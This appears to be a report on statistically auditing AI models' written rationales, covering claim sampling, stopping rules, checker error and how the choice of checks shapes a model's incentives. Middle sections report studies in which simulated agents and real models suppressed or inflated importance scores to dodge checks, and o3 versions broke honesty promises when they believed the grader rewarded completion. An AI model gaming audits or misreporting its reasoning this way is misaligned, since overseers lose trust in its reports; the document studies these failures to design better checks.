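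The correlation has to be estimated from data, and it varies widely. In an audit of how readily Gemini models flatter users, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt. With about 25 responses to each of the 350 prompts, the 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. None of these figures is for claims within a rationale, so an auditor would need a pilot sample to estimate ρ.

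The pilot should measure the outcome the auditor cares about, because a correlation measured for all errors may be wrong for rare, serious ones. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, sampled about 1,000 rows of data as whole documents and examined how precisely they could locate a cutoff on a score. They gave the same precision as 217 independent rows for a cutoff at the median and 621 for one at the 95th percentile. Noonan also shows that the average cluster size is misleading when sizes differ, because large clusters contain more pairs. If half the rationales supply two checks and half supply eight, the average is five, but the right value of m is (2² + 8²)/(2 + 8), or 6.8.

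The number of rationales matters too. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for the standard statistical correction, which makes results look too precise when there are fewer. Checking all 20 claims in each of 15 rationales would provide only 15 clusters, because each rationale counts as one.

### Four ways to choose the claims

In a simple random sample, every claim has the same chance of selection, so the share that fails is a fair estimate of the model's error rate. But the sample may contain few claims of an important type. If 100 of 1,000 claims are action claims, a random sample of 50 has about a 10% chance of containing two or fewer of them.

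Sampling by type, or stratified sampling, sets in advance how many items to check from each group. Auditors often group transactions by value. According to the international standard ISA 530, quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling*, making the items within each group more alike allows a smaller sample without increasing risk. Grouping a model's claims by type makes sense because error rates probably differ between types.

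Stratified sampling also lets a checker concentrate on the type most likely to fail, but this biases a simple count. In this invented example, a checker examines all the action claims and only a few of the others:

| Type | Claims in total | Checked | False among those checked | Estimated false in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 600 | 50 | 1 | 12 |
| Regularity | 300 | 50 | 5 | 30 |
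| Action | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 36 | 72 |

Of the 200 claims checked, 36 (18%) were false. This overstates the model's error rate because half the sample is action claims. To correct for this, the checker weights each false claim by the number of claims it represents. One in 12 observation claims was checked, so a false one counts as 12. A false regularity claim counts as 6, and a false action claim counts as 1. The weighted total is 72 false claims out of 1,000, or 7.2%.

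The PCAOB requires auditors to do the same arithmetic. They project the errors found in each group's sample to the whole group, add up the projections, and add the errors from any items they examined in full. The drawback of this correction is that a single result from a thinly sampled group can change the estimate a lot. One more false observation claim would have raised the estimate from 7.2% to 8.4%.

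A checker can also give more important claims a higher chance of selection. Financial auditors often do this by dollar amount, so that a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. In a rationale, the checker can weight each claim by how much the answer depends on it. Suppose the claim about the road post carries half the total weight and nine other claims share the rest. If only the post claim is false, the error rate is 10% by number of claims but 50% by weight. The uncorrected failure rate in a weighted sample estimates the second figure, which may be more useful for deciding whether to trust the answer. The weights are hard to set because claims, unlike invoices, don't come with a stated value. Intervention tests can supply estimates for a few claims, and the checker has to guess the rest. Using the model's own account of what mattered to set the weights would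 mean assuming that the account is faithful.

The remaining approach is to check whatever looks wrong. This is often the best way to find an error. If each of two false claims then has a 60% chance of being among the five checked, instead of the 25% chance under random selection, the chance of catching at least one rises from 45% to about 84%. But the results can't be weighted to estimate an error rate, because claims that looked fine had no known chance of selection. The American accountants' institute doesn't count scanning the books for unusual items as audit sampling, because auditors don't project the results to the rest of the accounts (AICPA, 2017).

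A checker with enough time can combine these approaches by examining the decisive claims in full, following up suspicious ones, and randomly sampling the rest. The random sample needs a separate tally, or the suspicious claims will inflate the estimated error rate. The model also can't predict which claims a random sample will include.

### When checking can stop early

If one false claim is enough to reject a rationale, the checker can stop after finding one. They can also stop once the decision would stay the same even if all the remaining claims were false.

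Changing the number of checks partway through is riskier when the aim is to show that an error rate is low. Suppose a checker wants to show that the rate is below 5% and plans 60 checks. One claim fails. The checker looks up how many checks would support the same conclusion with one failure, finds that it takes 93, and does 33 more, which all pass. The extra checks give the model a second chance. If the true rate is 5%, the model has a 4.6% chance of passing all of the first 60 checks and a further 2.7% chance of failing exactly one of them and then passing the next 33. The risk of wrongly accepting the model is therefore 7.3%, not the intended 5%, and allowing a third attempt would raise it further.

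The remedy is to set the rule for stopping before the first check. ISO (2022), the international standards body, describes a two-stage scheme for financial auditing and inspection in which a small first sample can be enough for a quick decision. A fully sequential test goes further and reconsiders after every check. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the usual method in the 1940s, and it uses likelihood ratios. To decide whether a model's error rate is 10% or 2%, the checker starts at 1 and multiplies by 0.90/0.98 for each pass and 0.10/0.02 for each failure. For a 5% risk of error in either direction, checking stops when the product falls below about 0.05 or rises above 19. A clean run of 35 claims is enough to favour the 2% rate, and each failure along the way adds about 19 passes to the number required. Two failures in the first five claims are enough to favour the 10% rate. (The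 test assumes independent results, so each claim should come from a different rationale.)

A failed check can also change what the checker should do next. IAEA inspectors calculate a follow-up sampling plan when they find a defect. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the cause of an error as well as its size, and says fraud usually calls for a broader review than a mistake does. In a model's rationale, a misread sign is a reason to check the claims that depend on it, while an invented search is a reason to check everything the model reported doing.

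### Reasons that the rationale leaves out

Checking more of the claims in a rationale, or even all of them, doesn't raise the chance of finding a reason that the model left out, because the checker samples only from those the model stated.

The PCAOB warns auditors that sampling a company's recorded debts can't reveal debts it failed to record. To find unrecorded debts, the auditor has to start from a source that would include them, such as payments the company made after the accounts closed, and work back to the records. Nuclear inspectors also check more than the declared containers. They wipe surfaces with clean cloth and analyse the traces, which may come from material the state never declared.

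For the road near Maribor, the equivalent sources are the tool log, which includes the page captioned "Near Maribor", and the photograph itself, in which a checker can mask features that the rationale doesn't mention. These methods may miss some influences. If the model recognised the photograph from its training data, the log wouldn't show this, and the model might still recognise the photograph with any one feature masked.

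## How a model's incentives change with the rule for choosing checks

The rule for choosing checks can change which claims a model makes, either because a prompt tells the model how the auditor picks claims or because a developer trains the model on the results of the checks. The sampling formulas don't account for this, since they treat a rationale's claims as fixed.

If vague rationales fail fewer checks than specific ones, reinforcement learning will push the model towards vagueness, even if it has no information about the checks.

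### What a reward for true claims teaches

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into this problem while training a small Llama model to write more accurate answers. Software split each answer into claims, searched the web for evidence and rewarded the model based on what it found. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

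The researchers went on to compare several rewards on six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answer was better than the original model's:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answer judged better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
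| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

An auditor who checked only whether claims were true would choose the model trained for accuracy and detail, whose answers GPT-4o rated lowest. The model's extra claims were true but less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance instead fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy.

A model can score well even more easily by repeating itself. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score for accuracy by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. A model can also score well by saying very little. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one small model with five published methods for improving accuracy. The version with the highest share of supported claims in biographies made an average of 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 for the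 original model.

The evidence that such rewards produce padding is weaker. Amatya and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. But after a short training run with that reward, only 36% of the model's biographies contained such claims, no more than with the other methods that gave answers of normal length.

A reward also can't improve claims that the developer never checks. If the developer always compares rationales with the photograph and never with the tool log, training may improve the model's descriptions of streets without reducing its claims about searches it didn't run. Training could even increase those false claims if rationales that sound thorough score better overall.

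### Scoring a model's account of what mattered

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a more precise version of the problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model answers a question about an input that divides into parts, such as the paragraphs of a text or the numbers in a maths problem. It gives each part an importance score, p, from 0 to 1. The correct score is the part's influence, Δ, which is the probability that the answer changes when the auditor replaces that part.

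The auditor can't observe Δ directly, so they run n intervention tests on the part and record D, the fraction in which the answer changed. For each part that the auditor checks, the model receives

−(p − D)²

The model scores zero on any part the auditor doesn't check and at most zero on any part they do check, so a check can only lower its score or leave it unchanged.

With few tests, D is a rough estimate of Δ, and even an honest model loses points. The average loss on a checked part is

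(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term measures how wrong the report is. The second is the error due to noise, which is the same whatever the model reports. Suppose Δ is 0.5 and n is 3. D can then be only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an honest score of 0.5 never equals D. The squared error is 0.25 when all three tests agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.028 otherwise. The average is 0.083, which matches the formula (0.5 × 0.5 / 3).

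If the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report, the model can't avoid the noise penalty, and it does best by reporting Δ. However, an auditor with a small budget may prefer to check the parts that the model rates as important. Under proportional checking, a part's chance of being checked depends on its share of the total importance the model reports. The model can then avoid the noise penalty for a part by giving it a score of zero, because that part will never be checked.

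To see how this works, suppose a photograph of a road contains a sign and a post. Masking the sign always changes the model's answer (Δ = 1), and masking the post changes it half the time (Δ = 0.5). The auditor can check one of the two, with three tests. The table gives the model's average loss for three possible reports:

| Rule for choosing the check | Honest (sign 1, post 0.5) | Post left out (sign 1, post 0) | Nothing reported (both 0) |
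|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to reported importance | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal chance for each part | 0.042 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 10% equal, 90% proportional | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.067 |

Under proportional checking, the honest report gives the post a one in three chance of being checked, and the model's average loss is 0.083. If the model leaves the post out, every check goes to the sign and the model loses nothing. When the post and the sign are equally likely to be checked, leaving the post out leads to an average loss four times that of the honest report.

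The paper's example, which describes a hiring decision between a punctual candidate and a more experienced one who arrives late, doesn't show this effect. Each part of the description has an influence of either 0 or 1, so the noise cost is always zero. Zhang and colleagues write that a rational model would report nothing under proportional checking, but an honest report would do equally well.

### A bonus for reporting, and a reserve of checks

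An auditor might try to discourage silence by adding a bonus, B, to the model's reward for each checked part that the model had called important. But this encourages the model to call irrelevant parts important. If the model gives a score of p to a part with no influence, it receives B − p² when that part is checked, which is positive for any score between zero and the square root of B. With a bonus of 0.25, for example, giving an irrelevant part a score of 0.3 would add 0.16 to the model's reward.

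Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always picks the report with the best expected score. They used influences measured on five Qwen and DeepSeek models, with 800 questions per model on social bias, arithmetic, reading and general knowledge. Under proportional checking, the agent suppressed 36.9% of the parts, giving them a score of zero although they had influenced the answer. Adding a bonus almost ended the suppression, but the agent then inflated 63.1% of the parts. When the choice of checks did not depend on the report, the agent scored every part truthfully.

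Under proportional checking, the agent probably hid every part that mattered, although these were only 36.9% of all parts. It scored the other 63.1% correctly, and these are probably the same 63.1% that it inflated for the bonus. The inflated parts had no influence, so their correct score was zero. Some of the hiding may have been arbitrary, because the agent gains nothing by hiding a part with a measured influence of exactly 1.

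As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving a small share of the checks for parts chosen regardless of the report. Reserving 10% restored about 98% truthful reporting in the simulation without increasing the total number of checks. Two other standard scoring formulas gave the same result, so the benefit doesn't depend on using squared error.

A theorem also shows that honesty beats total silence once the reserve exceeds a threshold that depends on the influences, but it doesn't cover a model that hides only some parts. In the road example, a reserve of about 4% is enough to make honesty better than reporting nothing, but leaving out only the post remains better than honesty until the reserve reaches about 18%. Even with a 20% reserve, the model does best by understating the post's score as about 0.45 instead of 0.5, because a lower score still attracts fewer checks.

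In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, honest reports did better than partly distorted ones once the reserve reached 10%. The difference may be that few of the measured influences fell between 0 and 1, where the penalty from noise arises. On the general-knowledge questions, for instance, the only change was to delete a fact, and a model set to give the same output every time should respond identically to all three deletions.

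Two changes make a small reserve work better when influences are intermediate. One is to run more tests on each part. With 30 tests instead of 3, the reserve needed to stop the model from leaving out the post falls from 18% to about 2%, although the auditor then can't check as many parts. The other is to offset the noise penalty by adding D(1 − D)/(n − 1) to the score of each checked part. The added term equals Δ(1 − Δ)/n on average, so an honest report would lose nothing, and any reserve, however small, would make honesty the best choice.

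A reserve is useful even if the model isn't trying to avoid checks. In one question from the study, Helen did badly on the maths part of an interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered that John was good at maths. Changing the candidates' identities changed its answer, but it gave identity a score of zero. Proportional checking would have sent 94% of the checks to two parts that had no effect, and none to identity. (Zhang and colleagues present this as hidden demographic influence, but if the test swapped the two people's genders, the correct answer may have changed too.)

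### Whether real models respond to the rule

Zhang and colleagues also offered the five real models a menu of reports, including an honest one, one that suppressed everything and one that inflated everything. When the prompt listed each option's expected reward and told the models to pick the highest, they almost always chose suppression under proportional checking and honesty under checks that ignored the report. This result mostly shows that the models can identify the highest listed reward.

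When the prompt described the checking rule without listing the rewards, the models adapted to it much less. In a longer version, the two strongest models played 20 rounds and saw their score after each one. They suppressed more under proportional checking, but Zhang and colleagues treat this only as evidence of the effect's direction.

Some models may respond to a rule for choosing checks even without seeing the payoffs, because training has taught them to work for whoever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. For others, the documents reversed these preferences.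 The researchers then gave the models a coding task that tempted them to break an explicit promise to be honest.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment didn't involve spot checks, and o3 is now an old model, but the results suggest that a model trained this way could be careful with the claims it predicts a grader will test and careless with the rest.

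### What carries over to claims about the world

Zhang and colleagues test for influence, not whether claims about the world are true. A perfect checker would pass every true claim about a road post, so an honest model would not be penalized for noise and would have no incentive to withhold claims.

Real checkers make mistakes, which can have a similar effect. The software that Amatya and colleagues used gives a true claim the same label as a false one if it can't find supporting evidence. Two people also labelled a sample of the claims, and where they agreed with each other, the software was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on such verdicts would reward a model for avoiding true claims that are hard to look up, such as the name of a village shop, in favour of well-documented ones.

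The reserve of random checks carries over only partly to ordinary rationales. If an auditor checks only the prominent claims, a model can protect an invented search by mentioning it in passing, and random checks prevent this. But Zhang and colleagues' auditor has a complete list of the parts of the input and can test one that the model scored zero. An ordinary rationale contains only what the model mentioned. An auditor could get closer to their setting by requiring every rationale to answer the same questions, such as what text is legible, whether there is a caption and which searches ran, and then checking some of the answers at random.

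Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tried a simple form of this with two agents running on GPT-4.1. A trader proposed deals and made up to four predefined claims about each, including its intent and whether the risk was within a limit. A risk manager checked some of the claims and rejected borderline proposals that came without any, which gave the trader a reason to make them. With claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline proposals, all of which complied with the limits. Without claims, it approved at most 9%. Much of that gap follows from the rule of rejecting borderline proposals without claims.

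Checking one random claim seemed to work about as well as checking all four. Among approved proposals, 0.6% broke the limits with one check and 1.0% with four. Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of a check with keeping the trader honest. In their main experiment, however, the rate was also below 1% when the risk manager checked nothing, so these figures don't show that the checks deterred the trader. The study also assumed that the checker never makes mistakes.

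### What human liars leave out

People who lie face a similar choice. A detailed story sounds more convincing, but each detail can give an investigator something to check. One solution is to give many details that nobody can check. A liar might describe being startled by a rabbit in a park and dropping their last cigarette, but not mention paying by card at a named café.

The verifiability approach to lie detection counts checkable details, such as activities that a named person witnessed or a camera recorded. In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) had 38 people write true or false accounts of a recent half-hour. The liars included fewer checkable details than the truth-tellers and about as many uncheckable ones.

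A meta-analysis by Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), *The Verifiability Approach*, combined 20 comparisons involving 1,532 people. On average, truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.42 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The difference is real, but it is a poor basis for judging one person. The number of uncheckable details didn't distinguish the groups, so there is little sign that liars usually pad their stories with them.

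Telling people about the method seems to make it work better. Truth tellers can add checkable details they hadn't thought to mention, while liars have few they can safely add. In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher collected statements from 44 mock criminals and 43 innocent people after warning half of them that investigators would look for checkable details. With the warning, truth tellers gave about 18 such details on average and liars about 7, an effect size of 1.14. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, reports an effect size of 0.80 across studies that asked people to include checkable details.

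Independent evidence for the method is weaker. In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 72 people, some of whom had stolen an exam. Everyone received the warning, and the effect size was about 0.5, less than half the original. Counting all the details, checkable or not, separated the groups better, with an effect size of 0.80. The paper also cites a review of 13 earlier reports on the method, all of which had at least one of its three originators as an author.

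Another meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), found an overall effect of 0.49, but a smaller effect when people had an incentive to appear credible. Training that rewards convincing answers gives language models much the same incentive.

The warning works on people because truth tellers have real details that liars lack. A model that invents a description of a photograph it never received also lacks such details, so asking it for more checkable ones may expose it. The request won't expose a model that had the photograph but wrote its reasons after deciding, because that model has real details to offer.

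## What checks cost and how often the checker is wrong

An auditor can ask a model for more checkable details, but someone has to spend time checking them, and some of the verdicts will be wrong. Both the time spent and the number of wrong verdicts depend heavily on who or what does the checking.

### Minutes and money

Checks take the least time and money when the evidence is already on the screen. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people recruited online each judged eight claims. They had two documents available for each claim, so they didn't have to find any themselves. They took just under 30 minutes on average and received £4.50, or less than four minutes and about 56p per claim. These figures include instructions, a practice example and a questionnaire, so the checking itself took less time and money.

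Finding evidence can take far longer. According to GeoSeer's *AI Agents vs Human Analysts*, analysts took an average of 67 minutes to locate a difficult photograph and 142 minutes for each of the ten hardest. GeoSeer sells a tool that does this in about a minute, so it benefits from making human work look slow, and its figures are only a rough guide. The figures are also for searches from scratch, and checking a place that a model has already named should be much quicker.

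Action claims are quick to check once the auditor has the log, because a program can search it. Looking up a record is quick if it is in a public archive, as most weather data is, and slow if the checker has to write to a town hall. An archived satellite image may be free to view, but a newly commissioned one costs money and can only show whether a building stands beside a road now, not whether it stood there last year. Auditors can time a few checks of each kind in the pilot sample they already need to estimate how errors cluster.

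### Which check to do first

If one failure is enough to reject a rationale, the order of the checks affects how long the audit takes. Suppose check A takes a minutes and fails with probability p, while check B takes b minutes and fails with probability q. Starting with A takes a + (1 − p)b minutes on average, because the auditor needs B only if A passes. Starting with B takes b + (1 − q)a. Starting with A is quicker when

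p/a > q/b

so the auditor should begin with the check that has the highest chance of failure per minute.

By this rule, a one-minute check that fails 5% of the time comes before a thirty-minute check that fails 60% of the time. Doing the short check first takes 1 + 0.95 × 30, or 29.5 minutes on average, and doing the long one first takes 30 + 0.40 × 1, or 30.4. The saving is small because the auditor usually needs the long check anyway.

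With more checks, the order matters more. Here are invented figures for the road near Maribor:

| Check | Minutes | Chance of failure | Chance per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the reverse image search in the log | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| Look for the black-capped post in the photograph | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Look up the rain near Maribor | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Match the road to street-level images | 60 | 40% | 0.7% |

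In this order the audit takes 51 minutes on average. In the reverse order it takes 68.

The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. It should count only failures that a second check confirms. Otherwise, a careless checker who rejects many true claims would go to the front of the queue and end the audits of good rationales early.

### Whether people look at the evidence

Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies that gave people links to an AI system's sources, only 10% to 28% clicked them. Their experiment put the documents one click away in the same window. A small language model had labeled each claim true or false, with a percentage for its certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and some saw neither. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or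 do more research.

Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations reduced checking. Without one, 83% of participants opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. Giving people a rationale may therefore make them less likely to check it. Participants who trusted the system more tended to rely less on the documents, although the correlation was weak (−0.29).

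Opening a document doesn't guarantee a good decision. Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. The researchers paid participants and excluded anyone who failed more than one attention or memory check, so ordinary users would probably check the documents less.

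### When a program can check everything

Sometimes checking takes so little effort that there is no reason to sample. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained a small model on logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules that use made-up words, such as "Alice is abcde", and offers four conclusions, only one of which follows. The answer depends only on the facts and rules in the puzzle, so a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, can check every claim.

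The researchers gave the trained model 500 new puzzles, with four attempts at each, and audited the 1,768 attempts that reached the right answer. Software extracted every statement that someone in the puzzle had or lacked some attribute, leaving out suppositions. The theorem prover confirmed 94.6% of these roughly 89,000 statements, which left an average of nearly three unconfirmed statements per correct solution.

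In 89.4% of the solutions, the earlier statements were enough to establish the answer. Some of the others may also have been sound, because the test could fail a solution that reached its answer by ruling out the alternatives. Wang and colleagues call this a faithfulness audit, but in this report's terms it measures truth and support.

They also audited a version of the model trained to imitate correct proofs. The statements in its puzzle rationales were true more often (98.2%), but its average score on eight standard tests of mathematics and science fell from 49% to 24% after the training.

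Even a complete check can miss what went wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) checked the equations in a weak model's solutions to maths problems and found that 67.1% of the wrong solutions contained no false equation. A model that misreads a question can do all its sums correctly. The researchers therefore added a second test. They change one number in the question, run the written solution as a program to predict the new answer, and ask the model the changed question. If its answer differs from the prediction, the solution doesn't describe what the model does. This intervention test needs neither a human checker nor a known right answer.

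Few rationales consist only of equations or simple logic. *VeryTrace* (2026), a system for checking written reasoning, recalculates the arithmetic steps but uses a language model to judge deductions expressed in words. Checking most claims about a photograph automatically will also require an AI model.

### How well AI models check

Bellingcat's geolocation trials show how quickly the quality of an AI checker can change. In June 2025 it ran 500 tests using 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of the same photographs two months later. Google's AI Mode came first, and GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn. o4-mini-high had identified one city street that GPT-5 Thinking placed in the wrong country. An auditor who relies on a commercial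 model should therefore test the new version whenever the company replaces it.

In the October 2026 round, the best results came from Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Postma and Ramalho scored the models in two ways because the usual formula, taken from GeoGuessr, gives nearly the same points for a guess 500 metres away as for one 5 kilometres away. A 5-kilometre error may not matter to someone checking that a road is near Maribor, but it would make the model useless for deciding which of two neighbouring buildings a missile hit.

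Bellingcat was responding to Anthropic's claim that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" at this task. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* compares the errors of Claude models on 6,000 photographs with those of GeoGuessr players. The human figures come from a 2024 study, so the players and the models were tested on different pictures. The models' photographs also come from a public collection that they may have seen in training, whereas Bellingcat used unpublished ones.

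The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, ran a smaller test on ten photographs from its staff's phones, described in 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 kilometres, but Gemini's was 259. The fact-checkers had also rated each picture's difficulty in advance. The one they thought easiest showed a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a legible bus stop sign, and Gemini placed it in Japan. People who check only the cases that look hard to them would miss such errors. (With ten pictures and one attempt at each, the ranking of the tools could easily change.)

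AI checkers can also misreport their own checks. According to its answer when asked afterwards, ChatGPT hadn't actually used the three-dimensional terrain matching in Google Earth. An auditor therefore needs the logs of both the checker and the model under review.

A sensible approach is for the AI to propose a location and a person to confirm it. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted in Willison (2025), compared the newer models to an electric whisk. It is faster than a hand whisk, but with either one "you've got to check if your peaks are stiff".

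Chatbots have a mixed record on claims in the news. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims just before it published its own findings. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. This is a count, not an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website gave correct answers about the same claims. OpenAI objected that Full Fact hadn't tested the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves.

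Full Fact asked the models again after publishing its article. Some gave corrected answers, often citing the article, but others repeated their mistakes. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then wrongly claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

When a chatbot gives the right verdict by citing a fact-check, it is passing on someone else's work. The same applies to the largest gain in Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The researchers asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. From their own knowledge, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances performance across the six ratings. Extra reasoning added an average of 0.06, and web search helped OpenAI's models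 more than Google's.

The researchers then supplied relevant summaries from a curated collection, and the best system's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. They conclude that access to the right information matters more than reasoning. But the summaries were of PolitiFact's own articles, so the models could often do little more than read off the verdict. The result is encouraging for claims that someone has already investigated, but we learn much less from it about how a model would check a claim about a road post that nobody has written about.

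### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes

Models often make the same mistakes, so auditors may not catch one model's errors by asking several others. In Full Fact's test, ChatGPT and three Gemini models all wrongly dated a video of a September 2025 march to May 2026.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this overlap in ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors. The design effect used earlier for clustered claims is 2.9 here (1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture.

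A different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper, faster models built for grading. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one of the grading models. Shared training is one possible reason, but the judges may also have read the instructions too literally, or the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions. The data couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

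Looking for disagreements won't reveal an error that every judge shares. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if the shared errors are also consistent with one another, they leave no contradiction to find.

Models can also rely on the same bad sources. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews, July 2026) reported one such case. In another, a Gemini model told Full Fact that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. A second model that opened the links would have found support for the claim.

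Human checkers can have the same problem with official-looking records. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that Yandex Maps hid under copied squares of fake forest. A checker who used only Yandex would have rejected a true claim about the site's buildings, which were visible in images from other providers.

### Correcting a failure rate for checker error

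Suppose a checker fails 12% of a model's claims, including some true ones, and passes some false ones. If the auditor knows how often the checker makes each mistake, they can correct the 12% figure.

Let t be the true share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the checker catches, and c the share of true claims that it passes. The observed failure rate, r, combines correct failures and false alarms:

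r = st + (1 − c)(1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (r − (1 − c)) / (s − (1 − c))

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives in this form. If the checker catches 90% of false claims and passes 95% of true ones, t is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%. For 1,000 claims, the figures are:

| | Failed by the checker | Passed by the checker | Total |
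|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 74 | 8 | 82 |
| True claims | 46 | 872 | 918 |
| All claims | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The checker is wrong about only 5% of true claims, but true claims are so much more common than false ones that more than a third of the failures are false alarms. The formula corrects the rate but can't identify the 46 false alarms, so someone still has to recheck a failure before rejecting a rationale over it.

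The auditor has to estimate s and c by running the checker on claims whose truth is already known, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. If the 95% comes from only 100 true claims, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which would put the corrected error rate anywhere from about 1% to 11%. When most claims are true, the auditor should therefore put much of the effort into measuring false alarms.

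*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction for a checker's errors becomes unstable when its denominator is small. The denominator is the share of false claims the checker catches minus the share of true claims it fails, so a weak checker makes it small. If a checker catches 30% of false claims and fails 20% of true ones, the denominator is 0.10, and a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected estimate by ten points.

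A clean result from a checker that misses most errors is weak evidence, and no correction can change that. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. The judge reported no failures in one set of conversations, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how many there were. If a perfect checker passes 60 claims in a row, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5%, but the limit rises to about 24% if the checker catches only a fifth of false claims.

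The correction also assumes that s and c are the same for all claims. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges making this assumption when it applied the formula to 65,704 pairs of review comments using rates measured on 164 pairs. A checker that rarely misjudges a road post may often misjudge whether a shower reached a particular valley, so each type of claim in a rationale needs its own correction. The rates can also change over time. If a developer trains a model on the checker's verdicts, the remaining false claims will tend to be the ones the checker misses, and the old value of s will be too high.
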